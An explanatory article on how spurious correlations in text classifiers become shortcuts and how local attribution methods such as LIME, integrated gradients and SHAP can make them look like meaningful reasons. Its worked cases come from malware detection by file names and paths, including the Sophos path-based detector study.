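# Spurious correlations that look like meaningful features in explanations of text classifiers, with cases from security and code

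## Classifiers, shortcuts and local explanations

A text classifier takes a string of characters and returns a label. Spam filters work this way, and so do many tools that sort computer files into malicious and harmless ones. *Would a File by Any Other Name Seem as Malicious?* (Nguyen, Raff and Sant-Miller, 2019) describes a neural network that classifies files by their names alone. For `ctvqzym.exe`, one of the malicious examples the paper lists, the network's only input was those eleven characters. On a test set of about 183,000 Windows files, it scored a randomly chosen malicious file higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 99 times in 100.

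Renaming a file doesn't change what it does when it runs. Nguyen and colleagues noted this and proposed using the network to decide which files to inspect first and to flag suspects when the files themselves are unavailable, but not to replace antivirus software. A detector that reads the name along with everything else may also come to depend on the name. An analyst who asks why it flagged a file may then get a single word, such as `payment`, that sounds like a reason.

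The name-only network can also serve as a partial-input baseline, which is a classifier given only a part of the input that should not be enough to predict the label. Such a baseline measures how well that part predicts the label anyway. The result shows that names in this collection predict the labels, but leaves open whether a detector given the whole file would use them.

### From tokens to a score

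Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, single characters or, in a file path, the strings between separators. *Learning from Context* (Kyadige, Rudd and Berlin, 2019), a paper from the security firm Sophos, uses the path `C:\users\Bob\appdata\local\temp\rar\payment.scr` as an example. The paper's detector reads paths character by character, but its explanations give scores to longer pieces, and this path has nine of them.

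The simplest classifiers attach a weight to each token and add up the weights of the tokens present. A neural network turns each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through layers of weighted sums until one number remains, the score $f(x)$. The sigmoid function then squeezes the score into a confidence between 0 and 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty averaged over labelled examples. For an example with true label $y$ (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless) and predicted probability $p$ of being malicious, the usual penalty is $-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$. This penalty does not depend on why a token occurs with a label. A positive weight on `payment` lowers it if malicious training files often contain the word, whether because criminals favour it or because one collector of samples happened to use it.

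A detector raises an alarm when its confidence passes a threshold. The threshold determines the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the detector flags. Kyadige and colleagues consider a rate of 0.1% or less reasonable for their uses. A low rate matters because harmless files are far more common than malicious ones; Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate of 80 to 1. Among 80,000 harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones, a false positive rate of 1% produces 800 false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% produces 80.

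### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Developers usually evaluate a classifier on held-out examples. They shuffle the collection, train on perhaps 80% of it and test on the rest. Shuffling makes the two parts alike, so spurious correlations in the collection appear in both. If 99% of the training documents that contain some word belong to one class, roughly 99% of the test documents that contain it will too, and a model that relies on the word will score well on both.

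*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The word "Posting", which comes from the message headers, occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts from the same collection, but only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects, where chance was 50% because there were 819 pages for each. After the researchers removed many such words by hand, a retrained version scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have favoured the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

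A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the collected data but is not expected to hold where the classifier is used. For a cue $c$ and a label $y$, the sign of it is that

$$P_{\text{training}}(y\mid c)\neq P_{\text{use}}(y\mid c).$$

Ribeiro and colleagues also created such links deliberately, by adding ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples in the first class and 20% in the second; in the test data, it appeared in 10% of both. With classes of equal size, a review containing the feature belongs to the second class with probability $0.20/(0.10+0.20)=2/3$ in training and validation, and $1/2$ at test time. They then trained pairs of random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, until they had pairs whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% while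 their test accuracy differed by at least 5%. Validation accuracy could not show which forest was better because the validation data contained the same false cues as the training data.

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on where the classifier will be used. Nguyen and colleagues discarded every file whose name contained "vir", "mal" or "hack", because the names came from the scanning service VirusTotal, and people who upload samples there may have added those labels themselves. An attacker has no motive to add them, so the correlation would disappear once the classifier was deployed. Random-looking names like `ctvqzym` are a harder case. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that large malware campaigns generate names by algorithm. If so, such names could also help identify malware outside the collection, even though the name itself causes no harm.

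A shortcut is a spuriously correlated cue that a trained model relies on. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a learned decision rule that should not be expected to survive a slight distribution shift, meaning a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Writers often use "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" interchangeably, as Filippova and Ebert (2022) do in a blog post with the same title as the paper. A developer can find a spurious correlation by counting labels, without a model, but showing that a model uses it as a shortcut requires experiments on that model. For example, a detector that never reads file names cannot use a correlation between file names and labels as a shortcut.

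One such experiment is a counterfactual edit, a minimal change to an input that removes or alters one feature and keeps the rest. For example, an analyst can rename `payment.scr` to `notes.scr` without changing its contents, then compare the scores. An edit can also keep the suspected cue and change the rest of the input. Filippova and Ebert describe film-review classifiers for which the phrase "7 out of 10" is enough for a positive label, even after an editor has made the rest of the review negative.

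### How local explanations assign scores

A local explanation is an account of one prediction, usually a list with an attribution score for each token. The main methods are easiest to compare on a toy network small enough to work by hand. Shorten the path to `temp\payment.scr`, and let $t$, $p$ and $s$ equal 1 when `temp`, `payment` and `scr` are present and 0 when they are absent. One hidden neuron computes $h=\max(0,\,p+s-1)$, so it is active only when `payment` and `scr` occur together. The output is

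$$f=t+4h-2.$$

The full path scores 3 (a confidence of 0.95) and an empty path scores −2 (a confidence of 0.12), which leaves a difference of five points to divide up.

**LIME**, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the 2016 paper, needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the input, each with some tokens missing, and records the classifier's score for every copy. Then it fits a simple linear model $g$ to those scores by minimising

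$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which tokens copy $z$ kept, $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\pi_x$ gives nearby copies more influence. $\Omega$ limits how many tokens the explanation may use. The fitted weights of $g$ are the attribution scores. Kyadige and colleagues adapted the method to file paths, using 5,000 copies per file, each made by deleting one random token or replacing it with a random string.

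For the toy network, a fit that treats all eight possible copies equally gives $g=-3+t+2p+2s$. A fit dominated by copies with a single token missing gives scores close to 4 for `payment` and `scr`. The scores therefore depend on the width $\sigma$, which the user sets. Many of the copies are also odd, such as a path with no file name, and the classifier's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real files.

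**Gradient scores** measure how fast the output changes when a token's embedding changes slightly. An embedding has many components, so the gradient for token $i$ is a vector that has to be reduced to one number. Bastings and colleagues compare several ways to do this, including taking the vector's length and taking its product with the embedding, $\nabla_{x_i} f\cdot x_i$, known as gradient times input. In the toy network, gradient times input gives scores of 1, 4 and 4, which add up to nine when only five points need explaining. Gradients can also give too little credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the function $1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, so its only input gets no credit for the output.

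**Integrated gradients**, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a computer takes 20 to 300 steps along the line. The scores always sum to $f(x)-f(x')$. For the flat function, the method gives $x$ the correct score of 1. For the toy network with an empty path as the baseline, the hidden neuron is inactive for the first half of the line and active for the second, so `payment` and `scr` get a score of 2 each. But if we treat the file type as given and include `scr` in the baseline, `payment` gets 4 and `scr` gets 0.

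**Layer-wise relevance propagation** starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed it for images in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and *What is relevant in a text document?* applies it to text classifiers. In the basic rule, neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to the signal $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ that each one sent:

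$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

The total stays the same from layer to layer. A common variant adds a small constant to the denominator, because a sum near zero would make the scores extremely large. In the toy network, the output of 3 splits in the ratio 1 to 4 between `temp` and the hidden neuron. The hidden neuron's 2.4 then splits evenly.

**SHAP** borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define a token's score as the average change in the expected output when that token joins the ones already known, taken over every order in which the $n$ tokens could arrive:

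$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all tokens and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the tokens in $S$ are known. If absent tokens count as zero, `payment` contributes 4 points when it is added after `scr` and none when it is added before, for an average of 2. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores that sum to the output, assign zero to missing features and never decrease when a feature's contribution grows. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates this result.

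| Method, on `temp\payment.scr` | `temp` | `payment` | `scr` | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, all copies equal | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| LIME, nearest copies only | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with `scr` | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| SHAP, absent tokens as zero | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

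The arithmetic in all of these rows is correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every local additive method depends on choices about what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the input with, and that a set of scores means little until its author reports those choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some methods are better than others at ranking shortcuts highest, and researchers can test this.

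### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model depends on, and plausible if a person finds it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating the two and argued for evaluating them separately. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

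Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. Readers who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation, so their approval of a list of tokens shows only that the list is plausible to them. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlighted content words and would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

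A more direct check is to erase the tokens with the highest scores and see whether the prediction changes. In the toy network, deleting `payment` drops the network's output from 3 to −1, so the token's high score is justified. The same network also shows why Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. If `payment` and `scr` are each given a score of 2, the explanation omits that neither token has any effect without the other. Any summary of a complicated model will lose some detail like this, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose, on a given task or even a given input.

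Faithfulness and plausibility describe the explanation and its reader. If `payment` ranks first in an explanation because the network depends on it, the explanation is faithful, and an analyst who has dealt with fake invoices will probably find it plausible. But the word may still have no connection with malware outside the training data.

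## Why an accurate explanation can make a shortcut look like a reason

A classifier with two features can show how a faithful, convincing explanation can still mislead. Suppose a security company collects equal numbers of malicious and benign scripts. For each script, it records whether the file name contains "payload", the security term for the part of an attack that does the damage, and whether the code downloads and runs a program. In this made-up collection, "payload" appears in the names of 90% of the malicious scripts and 2% of the benign ones. The code downloads and runs a program in 60% of the malicious scripts and 10% of the benign ones. Within each class the two features are independent, so a malicious script with "payload" in its name is no more likely to download and run a program than a malicious script without it.

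### The `payload` example

Naive Bayes, a standard method for this situation, compares how often each feature occurs in the two classes and adds up the evidence:

$$f=\ln\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{benign})}+\ln\frac{P(n\mid\text{malicious})}{P(n\mid\text{benign})}+\ln\frac{P(c\mid\text{malicious})}{P(c\mid\text{benign})}$$

Here $n$ is 1 if the name contains "payload" and $c$ is 1 if the code downloads and runs a program. The score $f$ is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the script is malicious divided by the probability that it is benign. The first term is zero because the classes are equally common. A name with "payload" adds $\ln(0.90/0.02)=3.81$, and a name without it adds $\ln(0.10/0.98)=-2.28$. The weight on the name is the difference between the two, 6.09. The same sum for the code gives $1.79-(-0.81)=2.60$. A script with neither feature scores $-2.28-0.81=-3.09$,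 so the whole classifier is

$$f=-3.09+6.09\,n+2.60\,c.$$

| "payload" in name | Downloads and runs | Score | Confidence | Per 1,000 malicious | Per 1,000 benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 5.60 | 99.6% | 540 | 2 |
| yes | no | 3.00 | 95% | 360 | 18 |
| no | yes | −0.49 | 38% | 60 | 98 |
| no | no | −3.09 | 4% | 40 | 882 |

With the threshold at 50%, the name alone determines every verdict, and the code changes only the confidence. On held-out scripts from the same collection, the classifier correctly labels 900 of every 1,000 malicious scripts and 980 of every 1,000 benign ones, an accuracy of 94%. A rule that uses only the code is 75% accurate. Training worked correctly, because the classifier assigns each row of the table to the class that is more common in it, and no other rule using these two features could do better on this collection.

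If attackers stop using the word, so that it appears in 2% of names in both classes, the classifier catches 20 malicious scripts in 1,000 and its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The code-only rule stays at 75%. Harmless scripts can also have the word in their names, because web developers call the data in a request its payload. If 30% of the harmless scripts at a web company did, the classifier would flag that 30% as malicious.

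Before any of this happens, an analyst might use LIME to explain why the classifier flagged a script with both features. The log-odds are already linear in the two features, so LIME's linear fit has no error and returns 6.09 for the name and 2.60 for the code at any neighbourhood width. If LIME fits probabilities instead, with all four feature combinations weighted equally, it returns 0.76 and 0.19, so the name still ranks first. Integrated gradients and SHAP, with absent features set to zero, also return 6.09 and 2.60. Erasing "payload" from the name drops the score from 5.60 to −0.49 and reverses the verdict. The explanation passes these faithfulness checks, and "payload" is the sort of word a security analyst expects to see.

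### What an attribution score leaves open

The example is a case of a general argument with three premises:

1. A local explanation method computes its scores from the classifier, the input and sometimes a set of reference examples.
2. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on whether it will hold where people use the classifier, and therefore on how the files there come to have their features.
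3. Two situations can be identical in everything the first premise mentions and differ in what the second one mentions.

It follows that no attribution score, however faithful, can settle whether a cue is spurious.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which two possible histories of the collection support. In one, a popular criminal toolkit writes "payload" into the name of every script it produces, and its users never change the name. In the other, the staff of a malware archive added the word when they filed confirmed samples. Both histories could produce the same training files, and so the same classifier and the same score of 6.09. However, the classifier would work until the toolkit changed under the first history, but fail on its first day under the second.

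*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) traces spurious correlations to a factor that is informative about both the features and the label in the training data. The archive's filing habit is such a factor, and it appears nowhere in the classifier. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) states that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires expertise in the subject. Researchers who plant an artificial cue in training data avoid this difficulty because they know where the cue came from.

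Explanations can still be useful under this argument. A score of 6.09 directs an analyst to the file name, and someone who knows how scripts get their names can investigate further. The argument also assumes that explanations are perfectly faithful, which is generous because researchers can measure faithfulness only through proxies that may disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

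### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

The argument would be much weaker if analysts could treat any high score on a single word as a fault. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) came close to this position in *Competency Problems*. They argued that in tasks requiring language understanding, no single feature should carry information about the label, so that with two classes $P(y\mid x_i)=0.5$ for every word $x_i$. On this view, all simple correlations between words and labels are spurious. Even "amazing" should not by itself indicate whether a film review is positive, because the word can follow a negation or be sarcastic.

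Gardner and colleagues modelled how such correlations get into data. A person draws an example from a balanced source, and if a certain word occurs with the negative label, throws the example away with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the examples containing the word, the share with the positive label is then

$$P(y=1\mid x_i=1)=\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

Collecting more data the same way doesn't reduce this bias. It only makes the bias easier to detect, using the statistic

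$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share, $p_0$ is the share expected without bias and $n$ is the number of examples containing the word. They applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Many more words failed than earlier analyses had suggested. The correlations also affected a model trained on the data. When it saw a single word and nothing else, words strongly tied to a class raised its average probability for that class by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with weakly tied words.

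On the example's 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign scripts, the test gives $z\approx29$ for "payload" and $z\approx19$ for downloading and running a program. The cutoff that Gardner and colleagues used for SNLI's 28,000 words corresponds to a $z$ of about 5. Both features fail by a wide margin, so the company cannot use the test to decide which one to drop. Gardner and colleagues wanted to know whether a machine understands language. They concede that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately, and a malware detector has the same kind of goal.

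Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with the example "the pizza was amazing". Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. We can easily imagine a reviewer who dislikes pizza, but not one who uses "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature never changes the label. Eisenstein proposed focusing on words that predict the label even though the label is counterfactually invariant to them.

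He also showed how rarely language would meet the stricter standard. His toy grammar produces sentences with a topic, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. For no part to predict the label by itself, positive and negative reviews must mention each food equally often, and exactly half of the sentences in each class must contain a negation. Even then, swapping "delicious" for "disappointing" would reverse the sentiment. A word can therefore affect the label without correlating with it, so counting labels can miss features that matter as well as flag irrelevant ones.

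Eisenstein's criterion separates the two features in the `payload` example. Renaming a script never makes it harmless, whereas removing the code that fetches a malicious program may. Applying the criterion requires knowing what makes scripts malicious, and Eisenstein argues that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without such domain knowledge. Even then, invariance only warns that a correlation may fail. If the criminal toolkit names its files "payload", the correlation may last for months although the name does no harm. Eisenstein responds that correlations without a causal basis are unlikely to survive a change of setting. This argument is particularly strong here because attackers can easily rename a file.

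Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, refined the distinction with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing a feature in an example that has it would change the example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a reader needs it but cannot judge by it alone. In the example, the file name resembles the director's name, while downloading a program is closer to "not", since ordinary installers also download programs.

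These differences affect how developers should test a classifier. If renaming a script changes the verdict, the classifier has a problem. If removing the download code changes the verdict, the classifier may be working properly, and a better test is to show it harmless installers that also download programs. But such tests are harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues tested the language model RoBERTa-large on sentence pairs that shared many words but in which the second sentence did not follow from the first. It scored 93.6% on pairs from its usual data and 56.2% on a purpose-built challenge set. Word overlap was high in both, but the challenge set also used constructions that were rare in training, so the lower score cannot be attributed to word overlap alone.

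### Odd cues and fitting cues

Domain knowledge helps most when a cue looks out of place. For the newsgroup classifier, LIME listed three header words, "Posting", "Host" and "Re", that have nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations of this classifier and of the cleaned-up version to online workers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw six documents, with up to six highlighted words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The study used 100 workers for each combination of methods, and every combination helped them choose well, even though the worse classifier had higher held-out accuracy.

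In a second experiment, workers marked words that the classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without them. Ten workers each cleaned the original classifier, five more continued from each result, and the third round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the outside web pages rose, and each sequence of three rounds took about 11 minutes of work. With the better method of choosing documents, workers removed an average of 200 words, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 words.

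Workers who follow this procedure and delete words that seem unrelated to malware would leave "payload" in place, and they might remove an odd-looking cue that would have kept working. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) makes the related criticism that the newsgroup study compared a classifier that fitted people's beliefs with one that plainly did not. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

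González and colleagues showed people explanations from pairs of question-answering models and asked which model was better. When the worse model followed a crude rule that people would find strange, participants chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients. The researchers then replaced it with a model that behaved more or less sensibly but scored about 20 points lower than the better one. Participants now chose correctly 52% of the time with integrated gradients, close to chance, but still 85% with plain gradients. Depending on the explanation method, people can therefore struggle to tell a model that behaves plausibly from a much better one.

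Adebayo and colleagues tested spurious cues more directly, in images of dogs. They asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a model for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among participants not told about possible spurious cues, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. The explanations caused some doubt, but no group clearly rejected the model. Among participants who had been warned, the only group that clearly rejected it, with a median of 2, saw explanations that measured the model's dependence on concepts chosen in advance. In an earlier study of images, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), ratings of a model that relied on the background also varied widely.

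Readers can even misjudge the score itself. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) assigned random scores to words in 150 short reviews and displayed them as colours. Fifty online workers then rated how important one word in each review had been "to the model", which gave 7,500 ratings. Although the colours showed the importance directly, the workers rated words with strong sentiment higher and short words lower. Showing the scores as bar charts instead removed the effect of word length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of the effects, including the one for word length, on Wikipedia texts and with SHAP values. If security analysts behave similarly, they may think "payload" is more important than its score warrants.

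These experiments support the point only indirectly, because none of them showed security analysts a shortcut that fitted their field. Explanations that language models write about their own answers raise the same concern. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the prediction was wrong.

### Automated checks for relatedness

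Reading explanations one by one is slow. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes TOKI, an attempt to automate the work. TOKI checks whether the words behind a correct prediction are related in meaning to the predicted class. It first explains the classifier's correct predictions on training examples and pools the important words for each class. It then uses embeddings to group words with similar meanings, and keeps the groups close to the class name as keywords. For a new prediction, TOKI counts a highlighted word as related to the class if the nearest word in the pool is a keyword. If the related words have a total score at least as high as the unrelated ones, it labels the prediction trustworthy. Six embedding models vote on the result.

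The baseline classifies any prediction with confidence below 0.9 as untrustworthy. The benchmarks contain many more trustworthy predictions than untrustworthy ones, so the table also includes the accuracy of trusting every prediction, calculated from the published counts.

| Benchmark | Predictions | Trust everything | Confidence rule | TOKI with LIME | Share of untrustworthy predictions TOKI caught |
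|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroups | 358 | 0.869 | 0.771 | 0.930 | 0.638 |
| Mental-health posts | 1,945 | 0.620 | 0.615 | 0.878 | 0.775 |
| Hate speech | 3,306 | 0.908 | 0.640 | 0.933 | 0.661 |
| Six other datasets | 245 | 0.922 | 0.861 | 0.922 | 0.737 |

TOKI beats the confidence rule on every benchmark. The abstract reports a 142% gain in accuracy, but the largest relative gain in these results is 46%, on hate speech. On the last benchmark, TOKI is no more accurate than trusting every prediction, but it catches nearly three quarters of the bad ones.

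These figures measure how closely TOKI agrees with people. Nguyen Tung and colleagues call a prediction trustworthy if it is correct and its reasoning is plausible, and the labels they score against come from human judgements or from words that people had highlighted. A perfect score would mean that TOKI reproduced human opinion about plausibility, including people's mistakes. The table below shows how such a check would probably treat four cues.

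| Cue | Related to the class in meaning? | Expected to hold in use? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that downloads and runs a program | yes | yes, though harmless installers do it too | pass |
| "payload" in the file name | yes | no | pass |
| Random-looking name from a current malware campaign | no | for a while | fail |
| "Posting" in a message header | no | no | fail |

The check gets the first and last cues right and the middle two wrong. Shortcuts pass when their words belong to the subject's vocabulary, and people are also most likely to accept them then. Nguyen Tung and colleagues acknowledge that a model may rely on "justifiable shortcut reasons" that cause trouble once the shortcut disappears. A relatedness check can still save time by filtering out cues that seem unrelated to the subject, but passing it is no evidence that a cue will keep working.

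### Which of two cues a model learns

In the `payload` example, the name dominates because it predicts the label better than the code does. Often two cues predict the label equally well, and nothing in the training data favors one over the other. If the name and the code feature always occurred together, a linear model's score would depend only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 8 and 0 would fit the training data as well as 0 and 8, and the two models' scores would differ only on scripts that had one feature without the other.

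For language models, the outcome is fairly predictable. Train the small model Qwen3-1.7B to separate Spanish code from English prose, then test it on Spanish prose and English code, and it sorts them by language. The same design works for other pairs of features. In experiments with 37 features, each feature $A$ received a single number $s_A$, its strength, such that

$$d_{AB}\approx s_A-s_B,$$

where $d_{AB}$ is how far the classifier leans towards $A$ rather than $B$, in log-odds averaged over the two kinds of test passage. The numbers work like chess ratings. Strengths estimated from the other pairs predicted the winning feature in 92% of cases for fine-tuned classifiers, where training adjusts the language model's own weights. For probes the figure was 97%. A probe is a linear classifier that reads the language model's internal activations and leaves the model unchanged.

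A short calculation suggests why a subtraction works so well for probes. Let $\delta_A$ be the average change in the activations when feature $A$ is present, and $\delta_B$ the change for $B$, and assume that the two changes simply add. The training classes then differ by $\delta_A+\delta_B$. Suppose the probe measures how far a passage lies in that direction. A test passage with $A$ but not $B$ lies $(\delta_A-\delta_B)/2$ from the midpoint, so its score is proportional to

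$$(\delta_A+\delta_B)\cdot(\delta_A-\delta_B)=|\delta_A|^2-|\delta_B|^2.$$

The classifier relies more on whichever feature changes the activations more, regardless of what the developer intended. For probes, the measured strength of each feature closely followed the size of the activation change. Fine-tuned classifiers followed it less closely, and some gave much more weight to short inserted strings than the activations would suggest.

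Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest. Lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest, although harmfulness did better in a larger model. A developer whose harmful examples all share a format may therefore train a detector that picks up the format instead of the harm. Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually moved fine-tuned classifiers towards it but hardly affected probes.

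A feature's strength doesn't fully explain whether a classifier learns it in fine-tuning. A classifier trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. The passages were also machine-written, and the paired features were perfectly correlated in training. In collected data the correlation is usually partial, so what a classifier learns also depends on how well each feature predicts the label, as it does for "payload".

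## A malware detector that read file paths

In 2019, Kyadige and two colleagues at Sophos found a shortcut in a malware detector they had trained on about nine million real files. They wanted to know whether using a file's path as well as its contents improves detection. Attackers often put malware in temporary folders or give it a name that invites a click, and analysts already use paths to check doubtful detections.

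### Three networks and a later month

The paths came from Sophos customers' computers. The company's records held each file's path and hash, but not the file itself. A hash is a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal characters computed from the file's contents. The researchers used the hashes to download the files from services that collect samples.

The training set had 9,148,143 files first seen between June 1 and November 15, 2018, of which 693,272 were malicious. The final test set had 249,783 files first seen in January 2019, of which 38,767 were malicious. No file appeared in both sets.

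One network read 1,024 numbers summarising a file's contents, such as byte statistics and header data. Another read only the last 100 characters of the file's path, and a third read both. The researchers trained each network five times from different starting weights and averaged the results. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the content network detected 54.7% of the malicious files, the path network 52.2% and the combined network 69.3%.

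That false positive rate allows about 211 false alarms on the harmless test files. At that rate, the path network found roughly 20,200 malicious files without opening any of them, only about 1,000 fewer than the content network.

Kyadige and colleagues included the path network to check that the combined network's advantage did not come from the path alone. The combined network passed, scoring well above the path network (0.693 against 0.522). But the path network is also a partial-input baseline, and its score shows that paths in this collection reveal a great deal about the labels. It does not show whether that comes from attackers' habits or from how the collection was assembled. A network that combined real evidence from the contents with a shortcut from the path would also outscore the networks that used only the contents or only the path.

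### Customers testing the product

The researchers used their version of LIME for file paths to find out which parts of a path mattered. They made 5,000 copies of the nine-token path ending in `rar\payment.scr` and changed one random token in each, so each token was changed about 556 times. About half of these changes deleted the token along with the separator before it. Deleting `payment` leaves a path that ends in `rar.scr`, so the folder name becomes the file name.

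The linear fit gives the original path as much weight as all the copies together, which keeps the fit close to the score it has to explain. A penalty on the size of the attribution scores pushes the scores of unimportant tokens to zero. The fit uses the detector's output before the sigmoid, which helps with confident predictions. A fall from 15 to 10 is large on that scale, but the confidence stays above 0.9999.

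Because each copy changes only one token, the method can miss redundant cues. If a folder called `malware` and a hash-like file name are each enough to trigger an alarm, deleting just one of them changes little, so neither appears important.

Even so, in an early analysis of 100 malicious test files, the ten tokens with the highest average scores were all hash-like names, hexadecimal strings such as one beginning `48bc9c40`. Their average scores ranged from 13.3 to 26.1. A score of 26 can raise the detector's confidence that a file is malicious from about two in a million to near certainty.

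Someone had named these files after their hashes. Tokens such as "malware" and "prevalent" also scored high. Kyadige and colleagues concluded that the files came from customers, possibly including other security organisations, who had downloaded folders of known malware to test whether the product would catch it. The names therefore reflected the customers' testing, not the attackers' behaviour. This is close to the second history imagined for `payload`, with customers in place of archive staff. The network had learned what a hash looks like and could not simply have memorised these hashes, because no file occurred in both the training and the test set.

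The later test month did not expose the problem, because customers were still running such tests in January. Splitting data by date reveals a spurious correlation only if the correlation weakens between the dates.

### What pruning the test set repaired

The researchers removed every test file whose path contained "malware", "prevalent", the company's name, or a string of ten or more hexadecimal characters, which came to 25,591 of 275,374 files, or about 9%. Their appendix also gives results for the full test set, so readers can estimate how much the cue had helped the detector.

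| False positive rate | Test set | Content only | Path only | Both | Gain from adding the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | full | 0.570 | 0.609 | 0.749 | 0.179 |
| 1 in 1,000 | pruned | 0.547 | 0.522 | 0.693 | 0.146 |
| 1 in 10,000 | full | 0.304 | 0.365 | 0.626 | 0.322 |
| 1 in 10,000 | pruned | 0.339 | 0.233 | 0.558 | 0.219 |

On the full test set, the network that used only file paths detected more malware than the one that used file contents. After pruning, the network that used contents detected more. Pruning also reduced the gain from adding the path by about a fifth at the looser false positive rate and about a third at the stricter one. These fractions are rough because removing files also changes the thresholds.

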